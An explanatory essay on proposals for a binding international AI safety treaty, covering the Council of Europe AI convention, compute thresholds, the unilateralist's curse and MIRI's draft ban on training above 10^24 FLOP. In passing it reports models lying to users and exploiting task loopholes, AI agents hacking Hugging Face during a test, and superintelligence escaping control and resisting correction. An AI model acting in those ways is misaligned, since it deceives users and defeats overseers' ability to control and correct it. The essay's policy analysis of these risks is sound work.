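# A binding multilateral AI safety agreement: design options and the unilateralist's curse

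## What a binding AI agreement is and what exists so far

A binding multilateral AI safety agreement would be a treaty under which at least twenty states accept legal limits on the development of the most capable AI models. Most proposals include the United States, the European Union and China. The limits would apply only above a threshold, which might be an amount of computation, a tested ability of the model or an estimated level of harm. As of November 2026, no such agreement exists. Governments have signed declarations about AI safety, and companies have made promises. Twenty states and the European Union have also signed one treaty on AI, but it concerns human rights and does not limit how powerful a model may become.

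Part of the argument for such an agreement comes from decision theory. If any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step on behalf of everybody, the most optimistic of them decides, so the group takes the step more often than it should. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. People disagree about whether it describes competing governments, and about more practical matters, such as how to check compliance.

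### How a text becomes binding

An agreement between states is legally binding if they meant to create legal obligations and then went through the steps of accepting them. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the rules for making treaties, a written agreement between states under international law is a treaty whether it is called a convention, a protocol or something else.

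The first step, negotiation, can be slow. The only existing AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union. According to the Council of Europe's own summary, a committee began studying in 2019 whether such a treaty was feasible, and a successor committee took over in 2022 to write it. The 46 members negotiated with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. China did not take part. Ministers adopted the text in May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

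Signing a treaty expresses a government's support for it. If the treaty requires ratification, most of the obligations come later, but signing still has some legal weight. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, cites Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, which requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

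Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty's obligations. It normally follows domestic approval. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. In the European Union, the European Parliament voted on the AI convention, with 455 in favour, 101 against and 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The ratifying government then deposits a document with the keeper of the treaty's records, who for the AI convention is the Secretary General of the Council of Europe.

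Even then the treaty may bind nobody, because most treaties need a minimum set of ratifications before they enter into force. The AI convention needs five, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. Once it has them, three months must pass, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the following month. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 January 2027, the three months would end on 10 April and the convention would enter into force on 1 May. Other treaties have very different rules, and some require particular countries to ratify.

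A state that objects to part of a treaty can sometimes join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a particular provision for that state. The AI convention permits only one reservation, which lets federal states adjust their obligations to the division of powers between central and regional government. According to a note by the Treaty Office of the Council of Europe (2025), a state cannot make a reservation after it has deposited its instrument. Leaving is much easier, since any party may denounce the convention at any time without giving a reason. The denunciation takes effect after the same period of just over three months.

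Declarations involve almost none of this. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) could cause serious harm. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report to the convention (2024) lists Bletchley among the "political declarations" that inspired the negotiators. A government that ignores a declaration may damage its reputation, but it breaks no law. If it breaches a treaty in force, the other parties have a legal right to demand that it stop and repair the damage, and in some circumstances they can suspend some of their own obligations in response. These remedies don't guarantee compliance. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, an appeal of September 2026, is also non-binding.

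Company pledges are further still from a treaty, because they commit no state to anything. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised, among other things, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. That promise is closer to a limit on development than anything in the Council of Europe's convention, but it is legally far weaker because a company can rewrite its own pledge. Official guidance can be voluntary too. *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a digest by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, reports ten optional practices that three US agencies published in October 2026 for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI.

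### Compute and the three kinds of threshold

An agreement that restricts only some models needs a way of picking them out. The most common proposal is to count the computation that goes into training, or training compute. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Training a language model means adjusting the numbers inside it, its parameters, again and again while it processes text. A standard rule of thumb puts the cost at about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or piece of a word:

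training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the total was about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

OpenAI never published the training compute for GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. As of 2025, the largest training run in Epoch's estimates was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly 25 times as much. These outside estimates could be off by a fair margin.

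A training run's total operations, measured in FLOP, are easy to confuse with hardware speed, measured in FLOP/s (operations per second). An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and in practice reaches perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that practical speed, GPT-4's estimated training would take one chip around 1,600 years and 20,000 chips about a month. This is why some proposals limit large clusters of chips as well as training runs.

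A compute threshold is an amount of training computation or hardware capacity above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model's provider then has extra testing and reporting duties. The Act does not ban training above this threshold, but a compute threshold could be used to trigger a ban, a licensing requirement or a requirement to file a form.

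A capability threshold depends on what a model can do in tests. For example, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal safety policy, a model counts as "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, and the company must then put safeguards in place before release. A developer can estimate compute from a training plan before training starts, but can test for a capability only once the model is at least partly trained.

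Risk thresholds are the most demanding of the three because they require estimating both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Civil aviation regulators, for example, accept a failure that would destroy an airliner only if they expect it about once per billion flight hours or less often. They can set this threshold because engineers have decades of data on how parts fail, but nobody has a comparable record for frontier models.

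### Why twenty countries

The threshold of "at least twenty countries" is meant to distinguish a multilateral agreement from bilateral deals and small clubs, which have different problems. It has no legal source. Two states are enough to make a treaty, and the Council of Europe's convention needs only five ratifications. A deal between Washington and Beijing would be bilateral, like the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. A pact among five or six like-minded governments would be a small club. With twenty or more members, the negotiators have to deal with states that build frontier models, states that make the chips or host the data centres, and states that do none of these things but would bear the consequences of an accident.

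The number of countries is still a crude test. Nineteen countries including the United States and China would matter much more for frontier development than forty without either. An agreement can also pass the test on signatures alone, as the existing convention shows.

### The Council of Europe convention

By 23 October 2026, twenty states and the European Union had signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl. Fifteen of the states are members of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026, bringing the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). Some commentators give much higher totals because they count the EU's single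 signature as 27, one for each member state, which would now make 47.

Only the European Union has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention is therefore not in force. It needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, because the Union is not a member. None has to come from a country with a frontier AI company, so ratification by Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino would be enough. The Council of Europe's summary page already lists the Union as a "party". Under the more careful terms used in the University of Oregon's database of environmental treaties, the Union would be a "ratifier" and would become a "member" only when the convention entered into force.

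After two years, which is not very long for a treaty, the convention has 21 signatures but only one ratification. Portfolio gives two reasons for the gap. One is that ratification has to go through domestic ministries, parliaments and legal reviews. The other is that entry into force would set up the Conference of the Parties, a standing forum that would interpret the convention and follow how states carry it out. Portfolio also reports the view of Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a treaty, but so far it works mainly as a signal, and governments can get credit for signing without changing much at home.

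If the treaty entered into force, each party would have to ensure that its public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A person whose rights an AI system significantly affects should be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and to complain to an authority with the power to hear the complaint. People should also know when they are dealing with an AI system. Governments would need measures to identify and reduce risks, including tests before first use "where appropriate". Each party would set up its own independent oversight and report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, then periodically. There would be no international inspectors, and states would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

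The convention's requirements are less clear for private companies. A party may either apply the convention's principles to them directly or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. Norway chose direct application, Ukraine chose other measures, and the European Union will rely on its AI Act. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) objects that neither the convention nor the Explanatory Report makes clear what those other measures are. The Explanatory Report does suggest that administrative and even voluntary measures can be enough. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, describes most private-sector activity as exempt and expects this to limit the convention's effect. "Exempt" is a little too strong, since every party must still address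 the risks from private actors in some way, though in practice a government could probably do very little.

The outright exemptions matter more here. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

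If a company trained a model with fifty times the compute of GPT-4 and kept it in the laboratory, the project would count as research and development. The convention would not apply, however capable or dangerous the model turned out to be, unless the company's tests could interfere with people's rights. If the company later released the model, the rules would in principle also cover its design and development, according to the Explanatory Report, but only after the release. The one provision that might help despite the exemption is the parties' duty to exchange relevant information, including about risks that arise in research.

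The Council of Europe states in its summary that its AI convention "does not regulate technology", because the drafters wanted a text that would outlast particular technologies. The convention's definition of an AI system covers both a program that ranks job applicants and a frontier model, and no provision distinguishes systems by compute or capability. The nearest thing to a prohibition is Article 16, which requires each party to assess for itself whether "certain uses" of AI need a moratorium or ban. This requirement does not cover the building of models.

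It is legally conceivable that the parties could add a threshold later through a protocol on frontier models, because the preamble allows for further instruments to supplement the convention. Such a protocol would face at least two obstacles. First, the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from the organisation's work, and a limit on frontier development that left out military projects would have a large gap. Second, China has not signed the convention. Because it took no part in the negotiations, it could join only after the convention enters into force and every existing party agrees to invite it.

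### Four positions on a stronger agreement

Views on a stronger agreement fall roughly into four camps. Some people want states to ban the development of AI above a fixed threshold. Others would allow it, but only for developers that meet international conditions. A third group prefers a more gradual approach, building common standards and an international institution before setting binding limits. The fourth group opposes a binding treaty because they think it would fail or do more harm than good.

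## The unilateralist's curse and the argument for collective decisions

Under a ban, a licensing system or a slowly built international institution, states would decide together about steps that each can now take alone. One argument for deciding together does not depend on greed, rivalry or bad faith. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates it with a scheme to cool the planet.

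Suppose that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could lower the earth's temperature by releasing sulphate aerosols, tiny particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation studies the question separately and honestly. Nineteen conclude that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but one concludes the opposite and releases the aerosols. The temperature drops by almost one degree for everyone, including the nineteen nations that decided against it.

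Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the unilateralist's curse to AI in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They expect even developers who try to act responsibly to disagree about what is safe, in which case the least cautious of them may determine the outcome.

### The model

Suppose N agents all want the common good, and each can carry out a particular initiative alone. The initiative's true value, V*, is positive if it would make the world better and negative if it would make the world worse. V* is the same whoever acts, and nobody knows it. Each agent's estimate equals V* plus a random error d. The errors are independent and have distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. Each agent acts if its own estimate is positive.

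Now suppose that V* is negative, so that the right decision is to do nothing. An agent wrongly goes ahead if V* + d is greater than zero, which means that d must be greater than −V*. The probability of this is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

The agent holds back with probability 1 − p. Because the errors are independent, all N agents hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore

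P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N

For example, let V* be −1 and let the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1. An agent then wrongly goes ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation, so p is about 15.9 per cent and a single agent decides correctly about five times in six. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is 29 per cent with two agents, 50 per cent with four, 58 per cent with five, and 97 per cent with twenty, as in the aerosol case.

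These figures depend heavily on how bad the initiative is compared with the size of the errors. The same formula gives the following chances that at least one agent goes ahead:

| Number of agents | V* = −1 | V* = −2 | V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 29% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 3% |

The unilateralist's curse is mainly a problem for initiatives whose harm is about as large as people's uncertainty about them. If an AI project were obviously dangerous, nearly all of twenty well-meaning governments would leave it alone, and the argument for a treaty would need a basis other than the curse.

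Separate decisions do far less damage when an initiative is good. With V* at +1 and five agents, a good initiative is missed only if all five underestimate its value by enough to hold back, which happens about once in ten thousand cases. Nearly all the group's mistakes are therefore harmful initiatives that go ahead, even though each agent is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it.

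The harm is worst when nobody can undo the action. Bostrom and colleagues think the problem persists in a milder form even when somebody can, because the group wastes resources reversing mistakes, notices the damage late, or has agents who disagree and keep undoing each other's actions.

### Auctions and juries

Economists knew of a similar problem, the winner's curse, long before 2016. When several bidders compete for something of uncertain value, the one with the highest estimate usually wins, and that estimate is probably too high. The more bidders there are, the more likely it is that at least one has badly overestimated the value and will overpay. The unilateralist's curse has the same structure, except that the unilateralist wants to do good for everybody, while the bidder wants a bargain for itself.

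In the model, the problem arises because the outcome depends only on the highest estimate. It arises even if no agent is selfish or optimistic by temperament, since the errors average out at zero. Selfishness can still make it worse, because an agent's own interest may differ from the common good.

Majority voting gives almost the opposite result. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows if each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. In the example with V* at −1, a majority of five agents would wrongly approve the initiative about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent when each can act alone. With twenty agents, at least eleven would have to make the same mistake, which happens less than once in ten thousand cases. Bostrom and colleagues call the curse "the obverse" of Condorcet's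 theorem. Adding people improves the average estimate but pushes the highest one further from the truth.

Both results assume that governments judge independently, which is a strong assumption. If all twenty relied on a single scientific report and copied its error exactly, they would all be right or all be wrong. The chance of a mistaken release would then be 16 per cent whatever the number of governments, and voting wouldn't reduce it. Real governments probably share some sources and have some of their own, so the 97 per cent shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

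### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy they call the principle of conformity. Under this principle, anyone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole would no longer be expected to act too often. The principle also covers the reverse case, in which any one agent can block a joint action and the most pessimistic agent therefore decides the outcome. There are three ways to follow it, each with different requirements.

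The most obvious remedy is collective deliberation, in which the agents share their data and reasoning and, with luck, come to agree. This can work well, but communication takes time, and the agents may not know who the others are. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous. A scientist who has made an airborne strain of HIV cannot consult every other scientist about whether to publish without giving the discovery away. A government that had found a cheap way to train a dangerous model would face much the same problem. And people who have seen all the same evidence often still disagree.

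Another way is meta-rationality, in which each agent allows for the curse in its own calculations. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that ideally rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions and have common knowledge of each other's conclusions. Few real disputes meet those conditions, but an agent can adjust for the curse without talking to anyone. Experienced bidders lower their bids because they know that winning suggests they overestimated. Similarly, an agent in a unilateralist situation can work out what the initiative is worth assuming that its own estimate is the highest of all.

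Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious such agents should be. They assume that the true values of initiatives and the errors in agents' estimates both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If only one agent is able to act, it should go ahead on any positive estimate. If there are two agents, each should act only when its estimate is above 0.54. With four, the threshold rises to 1.

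If four agents face an initiative worth −1, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half when they act on any positive estimate, but only about 9 per cent with the threshold at 1. The higher threshold also makes them more likely to miss a good initiative. If the initiative is worth +1, the chance that nobody acts rises from less than 0.1 per cent to about 6 per cent. To calculate the threshold, each agent has to know how many others there are, how good their information is and that they are using the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt that people can often do this, since humans are only roughly rational and real benefits and harms seldom reduce to one number.

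That leaves moral deference, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". An agent may still believe the group is wrong, but it accepts the group's decision about whether to act. Almost any rule that gives the decision to one person or body will work. Their oddest example is a rule that only the tallest agent may decide. In the case with V* at −1, that rule cuts the risk to the 16 per cent that a lone agent would run, however many agents there are. But it also exposes everyone to the tallest agent's prejudices, and nobody would agree to it.

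### From deference to treaties

Most people already defer to laws and customs, so a more realistic rule is to follow existing institutions wherever general obedience to them would lift the curse. The institution can be a voluntary agreement. For example, after two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought would help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and take outside advice before publishing them.

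If a country has a single regulator for a dangerous activity, one company's unusual optimism no longer matters. But if every country has its own regulator, the activity will go ahead wherever the regulator is most favourable to it. Bostrom and colleagues note that deferring to national laws then recreates the problem between nations. In the numerical example, if twenty honest regulators judge independently, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of them permits a harmful project, the same as for twenty honest companies.

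Where no institution covers the whole group, the agents can create one. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) until they could discuss the risks. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for restarting the work. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a model for groups that lack a procedure for joint decisions. They also suggest that agents hold a majority vote and respect the result, or, if they can't communicate, that each agent imagine how such a vote would go.

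A treaty is the natural form for such a procedure when the activity crosses borders. States that can each develop a dangerous system alone would agree in advance on who decides, and then abide by the decision even when they think it is mistaken. The 2016 paper doesn't discuss AI treaties, so the case for a treaty is a short inference from its argument.

It is much less clear who should vote. Limiting the vote to states able to carry out the initiative usually makes the voters easy to identify, but it also skews the result. Some countries may lack the capability because they judged the project harmful and never pursued it, which would leave only voters who liked the idea from the start. The consequences may also fall on millions of people who have no vote. These are reasons to include states without frontier developers. There is also a case for excluding some states. Bostrom and colleagues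 imagine five nations voting on a geoengineering project. Four agree to respect the result, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead regardless. Letting the fifth nation influence the others seems unfair when it will not accept the same constraint, and excluding it might give it a reason to change its mind.

An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) raises a more awkward worry, dropped from the published paper, that better coordination helps whoever is coordinating. In its example, any member of a cartel of mafia bosses could break it up by leaving, and the rest of society is better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate. A treaty among a few powerful states might likewise benefit the signatories at everyone else's expense, even if it completely removed the bias towards rash action among them.

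The argument also leaves open what the group should decide. It supports a joint decision about frontier AI, which could be to go ahead. Someone who wants a ban therefore needs further evidence that development above some line is harmful. The curse does give a reason to distrust a single developer's or government's confidence in proceeding, even after it has looked into the matter.

### Would rational agents fall for it?

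In the basic model, agents act on their own estimates without considering what it would mean to be the only one acting. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that well-meaning agents who thought the matter through would not behave this way. Its mathematics comes from a 1998 paper on jury voting by the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer.

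Suppose that N scientists must each decide whether to write a paper that may be dangerous. Beforehand, the paper is as likely to be good for the world as bad. Each scientist has a private impression that is correct with probability a, which is greater than one half. Now imagine that everybody simply follows their own impression, and that one scientist has a favourable one. Her choice makes no difference if somebody else is going to write the paper anyway, so she needs to think only about the case in which nobody else will. But in that case all the others must have unfavourable impressions. For her, the probability that the paper is good is then

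1 / (1 + (a / (1 − a))^(N − 2))

Suppose there are three scientists, each right 75 per cent of the time, and only one thinks they should speak out. The chance that she is right is 25 per cent. With fifteen scientists, it is less than one in a million. Her choice matters only when all the others stay silent, so she should stay silent too. A group of rational people therefore would not keep acting on their own impressions.

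But universal silence isn't stable either. If everyone stays silent whatever they think, a scientist learns nothing from the others' silence and should go back to trusting her own impression. In equilibrium, scientists with unfavourable impressions never write the paper, and those with favourable ones write it only some of the time. If there are fifteen scientists, their impressions are 75 per cent accurate, and each is willing to publish whenever the paper is more likely good than bad, then each scientist with a favourable impression writes it about 15 per cent of the time.

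This corrects the common belief that altruists acting alone are bound to cause harm if there are enough of them. As the group grows, the chance of a mistake levels off below certainty. Bostrom and his co-authors had seen part of this. In a note to the 2013 version, they describe agents who each see a green or a red light, where green is right 75 per cent of the time, and observe that always acting on green does worse than acting on it only sometimes. They cite Armstrong (2012), *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralists Curse*, for the proof that such strategies can form an equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing its own behaviour.

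The correction weakens the case for collective decisions less than one might expect. If the paper is harmful, fifteen scientists who follow their own impressions will publish it 99 per cent of the time. According to the formulas in *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, fifteen rational scientists still publish it about 43 per cent of the time, and they fail to publish a good paper about 18 per cent of the time. Across good and bad papers together, they are wrong roughly 30 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for any one of them deciding alone and less than 2 per cent for a majority vote among the fifteen. The post recommends collaboration for this reason.

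The evidence on whether real people reason this way is mixed. The post cites one study in which individual jurors responded to the strategic logic of unanimous verdicts, and another in which firms bidding in US federal auctions adjusted very well for the winner's curse. But Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Econometrica*, start from evidence that people do not fully allow for how other people's actions depend on what those people know. In their model, players correctly predict how often others will act but underestimate how much those actions reveal, which is what the rational scientist needs to infer from her colleagues' silence.

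Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, studied the question more directly in eight experiments on people who shared a goal but had different information. Some of the participants were elected policymakers and doctors. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a simulation written for a course, reconstructs one of the games. A reward is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each player privately receives a hint and is told its reliability, which ranges from 51 to 100 per cent. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on box B. When the simulated players use a rule fitted to the experimental data, they wrongly impose box B more often as the group grows, and they do much worse than players using the equilibrium thresholds. A student's approximation is weak evidence about human behaviour, but it suggests that people don't become cautious enough on their own.

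### Institutions that already do the work

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks how often it matters. He argues that societies have often dealt with the problem already, without anybody needing to be especially rational. A researcher who finds a promising anti-malaria molecule with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later stages of drug development exist to catch such dangers. Markets rely on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think are worthless, and most of those ideas are worthless. He also thinks it very unlikely that a single city would start a geoengineering project against the wishes of the rest of the world. Governments negotiate at length on matters such as pollution until the powerful ones at least grudgingly accept the result, and they share information and estimates as they negotiate.

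This is a good objection to applying the principle of conformity everywhere but a poor one to an AI treaty, because the habit of making international agreements is what reassures Armstrong about geoengineering. He thinks the curse is still serious where there is a small risk of extreme harm, where regulation is weak, and where the technology is new, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. Writing in 2016, he explicitly excluded the AI of that time. Governments have since adopted some rules and set up safety institutes, but the decision that matters most here, whether to limit frontier development, is still not covered by a binding agreement between them.

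### The historical record

The objection that Bostrom and his co-authors find hardest to answer is that much of what we now regard as progress was brought about by people who acted against the judgment of nearly everyone around them. In the 2013 version, they admit that their principle could be taken to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the earth goes round the sun, an implication they call embarrassing. The published paper leaves Galileo out but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak.

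Bostrom and colleagues also give examples on the other side, though fewer. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The physicist Joseph Rotblat at first kept quiet about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. He changed his mind when war broke out because he feared a German bomb, and according to the paper, he then set off the British atomic project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether he was wrong to act.

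Their replies vary in strength. One is that we may remember the successful rebels and forget the failures. Another is that unilateral action may have been useful because it counteracted excessive deference to authority, in which case the curse was real but offset another bias. If that deference has weakened, as they suspect it has in science, the offset is no longer needed. The 2013 version adds that humanity may just have been lucky, since the risks of scientific progress may amount to one large bet on innovation, and an unwise bet can still pay off. This last reply is hard to test and could explain away almost any record of success.

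Another LessWrong post, Hornbein's *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes the concession much further. His examples are Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler, Stanislav Petrov (the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm) and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Hornbein thinks the pressures to conform are as strong as ever. Dissenters still lose funding and promotion, or end up in court or prison, and finding a better way of doing things is hard in any case. He argues that a general principle of conformity would add one more obstacle, and that people who oppose a particular action should argue about its specific harms.

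Several of his examples don't fit the model, which concerns people who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. A commenter on the post points out that Galileo and Ellsberg don't fit. Tubman did not share a goal with the slaveholders, nor did Schindler with the Nazis. Semmelweis is a better case, because the doctors who rejected his advice presumably wanted their patients to live. Another commenter thinks past experience is a poor guide because a single invention may now have irreversible effects on everyone. Someone else replies that people in every age could have said the same about their own time.

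Hornbein accepts that some areas need special caution, such as sharing weapons technology, but he thinks people already understand the dangers there well and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor part of the problem. The first claim looks doubtful for frontier AI, because governments and developers disagree widely about how dangerous the next generation of models will be. The second is harder to dismiss, because if the main actors are pursuing profit or national advantage, a theory about mistaken altruists may describe only a small share of the risk.

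## The case for banning development above a fixed line

People who want an outright ban on the most powerful AI expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to escape its makers' control whether they are mistaken altruists or are chasing profit. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a possible treaty, Scher (2025) sums up the view that if anyone develops it anywhere, "it's a threat to people everywhere".

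Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades. He and his colleagues have since drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out its fifteen articles, explains each one and names the older treaties they draw on.

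### Why so early, and why everyone

The argument starts from the fact that developers train AI models instead of programming their behaviour line by line. Training sets a model's parameters, and engineers cannot adjust them afterwards to give the model a particular goal. Scher and colleagues point out that current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' efforts to stop them. They expect the problem to be much harder in a system that could resist correction, where developers may not get a second attempt.

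Scher and colleagues admit that they don't fully defend this claim and rely on expert opinion instead. In a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey measures worry rather than risk, and most respondents put the chance below 10 per cent. But the argument requires only a modest probability. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear regulators take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

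Waiting until a model shows signs of danger is risky, because nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do before training it. Scher compares this to "driving a car towards a cliff edge in the fog". Stopping late is also harder than stopping early. As long as no existing model is dangerous, governments can let people run the models they have and police only the training of new ones. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments must also control who runs it and for what, which takes much more intrusive checks. By then more chips will have spread, and some states may have built secret data centres. An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That draft advises against merely preparing to shut down later, on the grounds that the situation probably won't become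 much clearer in time.

It is unclear how long a ban that covers only training would be enough. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025, more than a year ago, that running the models of the day would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test run by OpenAI. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, claims in *Statement* (2026) that companies "have already lost control of their products". The hack falls far short of superintelligence, but it makes it harder to assume that a ban can leave existing models unrestricted.

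The ban must also cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses, and catching up with today's best models isn't the same as reaching superintelligence.

Fear of being overtaken also helps explain why some people keep building what they say is dangerous. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, and has indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him. This differs from the unilateralist's curse because it can arise even when nobody involved thinks the project is a good idea. A ban that applied to everyone would address both problems.

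### The purpose and the limits on training

In Article I of MIRI's draft, each party promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. This follows Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which the nuclear powers promise not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues made their version stricter because the NPT didn't stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring them, and because they think one superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Since nobody knows where the point of no return lies, the parties must also avoid anything that would "materially advance" towards it.

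Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the article presumes that any unauthorized development beyond the agreement's training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, without requiring proof of what the developer intended.

The limits themselves are in Article IV:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
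| New model, up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low, at about a twentieth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4 and a five-hundredth of that for Grok 4. Scher and colleagues describe it as slightly below the level of models near the state of the art in August 2025. That description fits DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but not the largest American models. They count between 50 and 100 existing models above the limit. They chose this limit because they believe that models of this size are safe with current training methods, and because it leaves some margin for better methods.

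Governments have accepted numerical limits before, sometimes below what they already had. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to give up more than four thousand warheads. But those governments were limiting their own weapons, whereas AI belongs mostly to private companies, as Scher acknowledges, and its civilian uses are much harder to separate from its dangers.

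A developer who wants to train a model in the monitored band must show officials all the training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China must be present at the site, and both must approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, because a new technique would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research. Officials can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Under Article XIII, they can also test the finished model, which helps them learn whether the same amount of compute now produces a more capable system than before.

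Without the separate limit on further training, or post-training, a developer could keep improving a large model built before the agreement. Many such models are already public and nobody can recall them, but major modifications still need a lot of computation.

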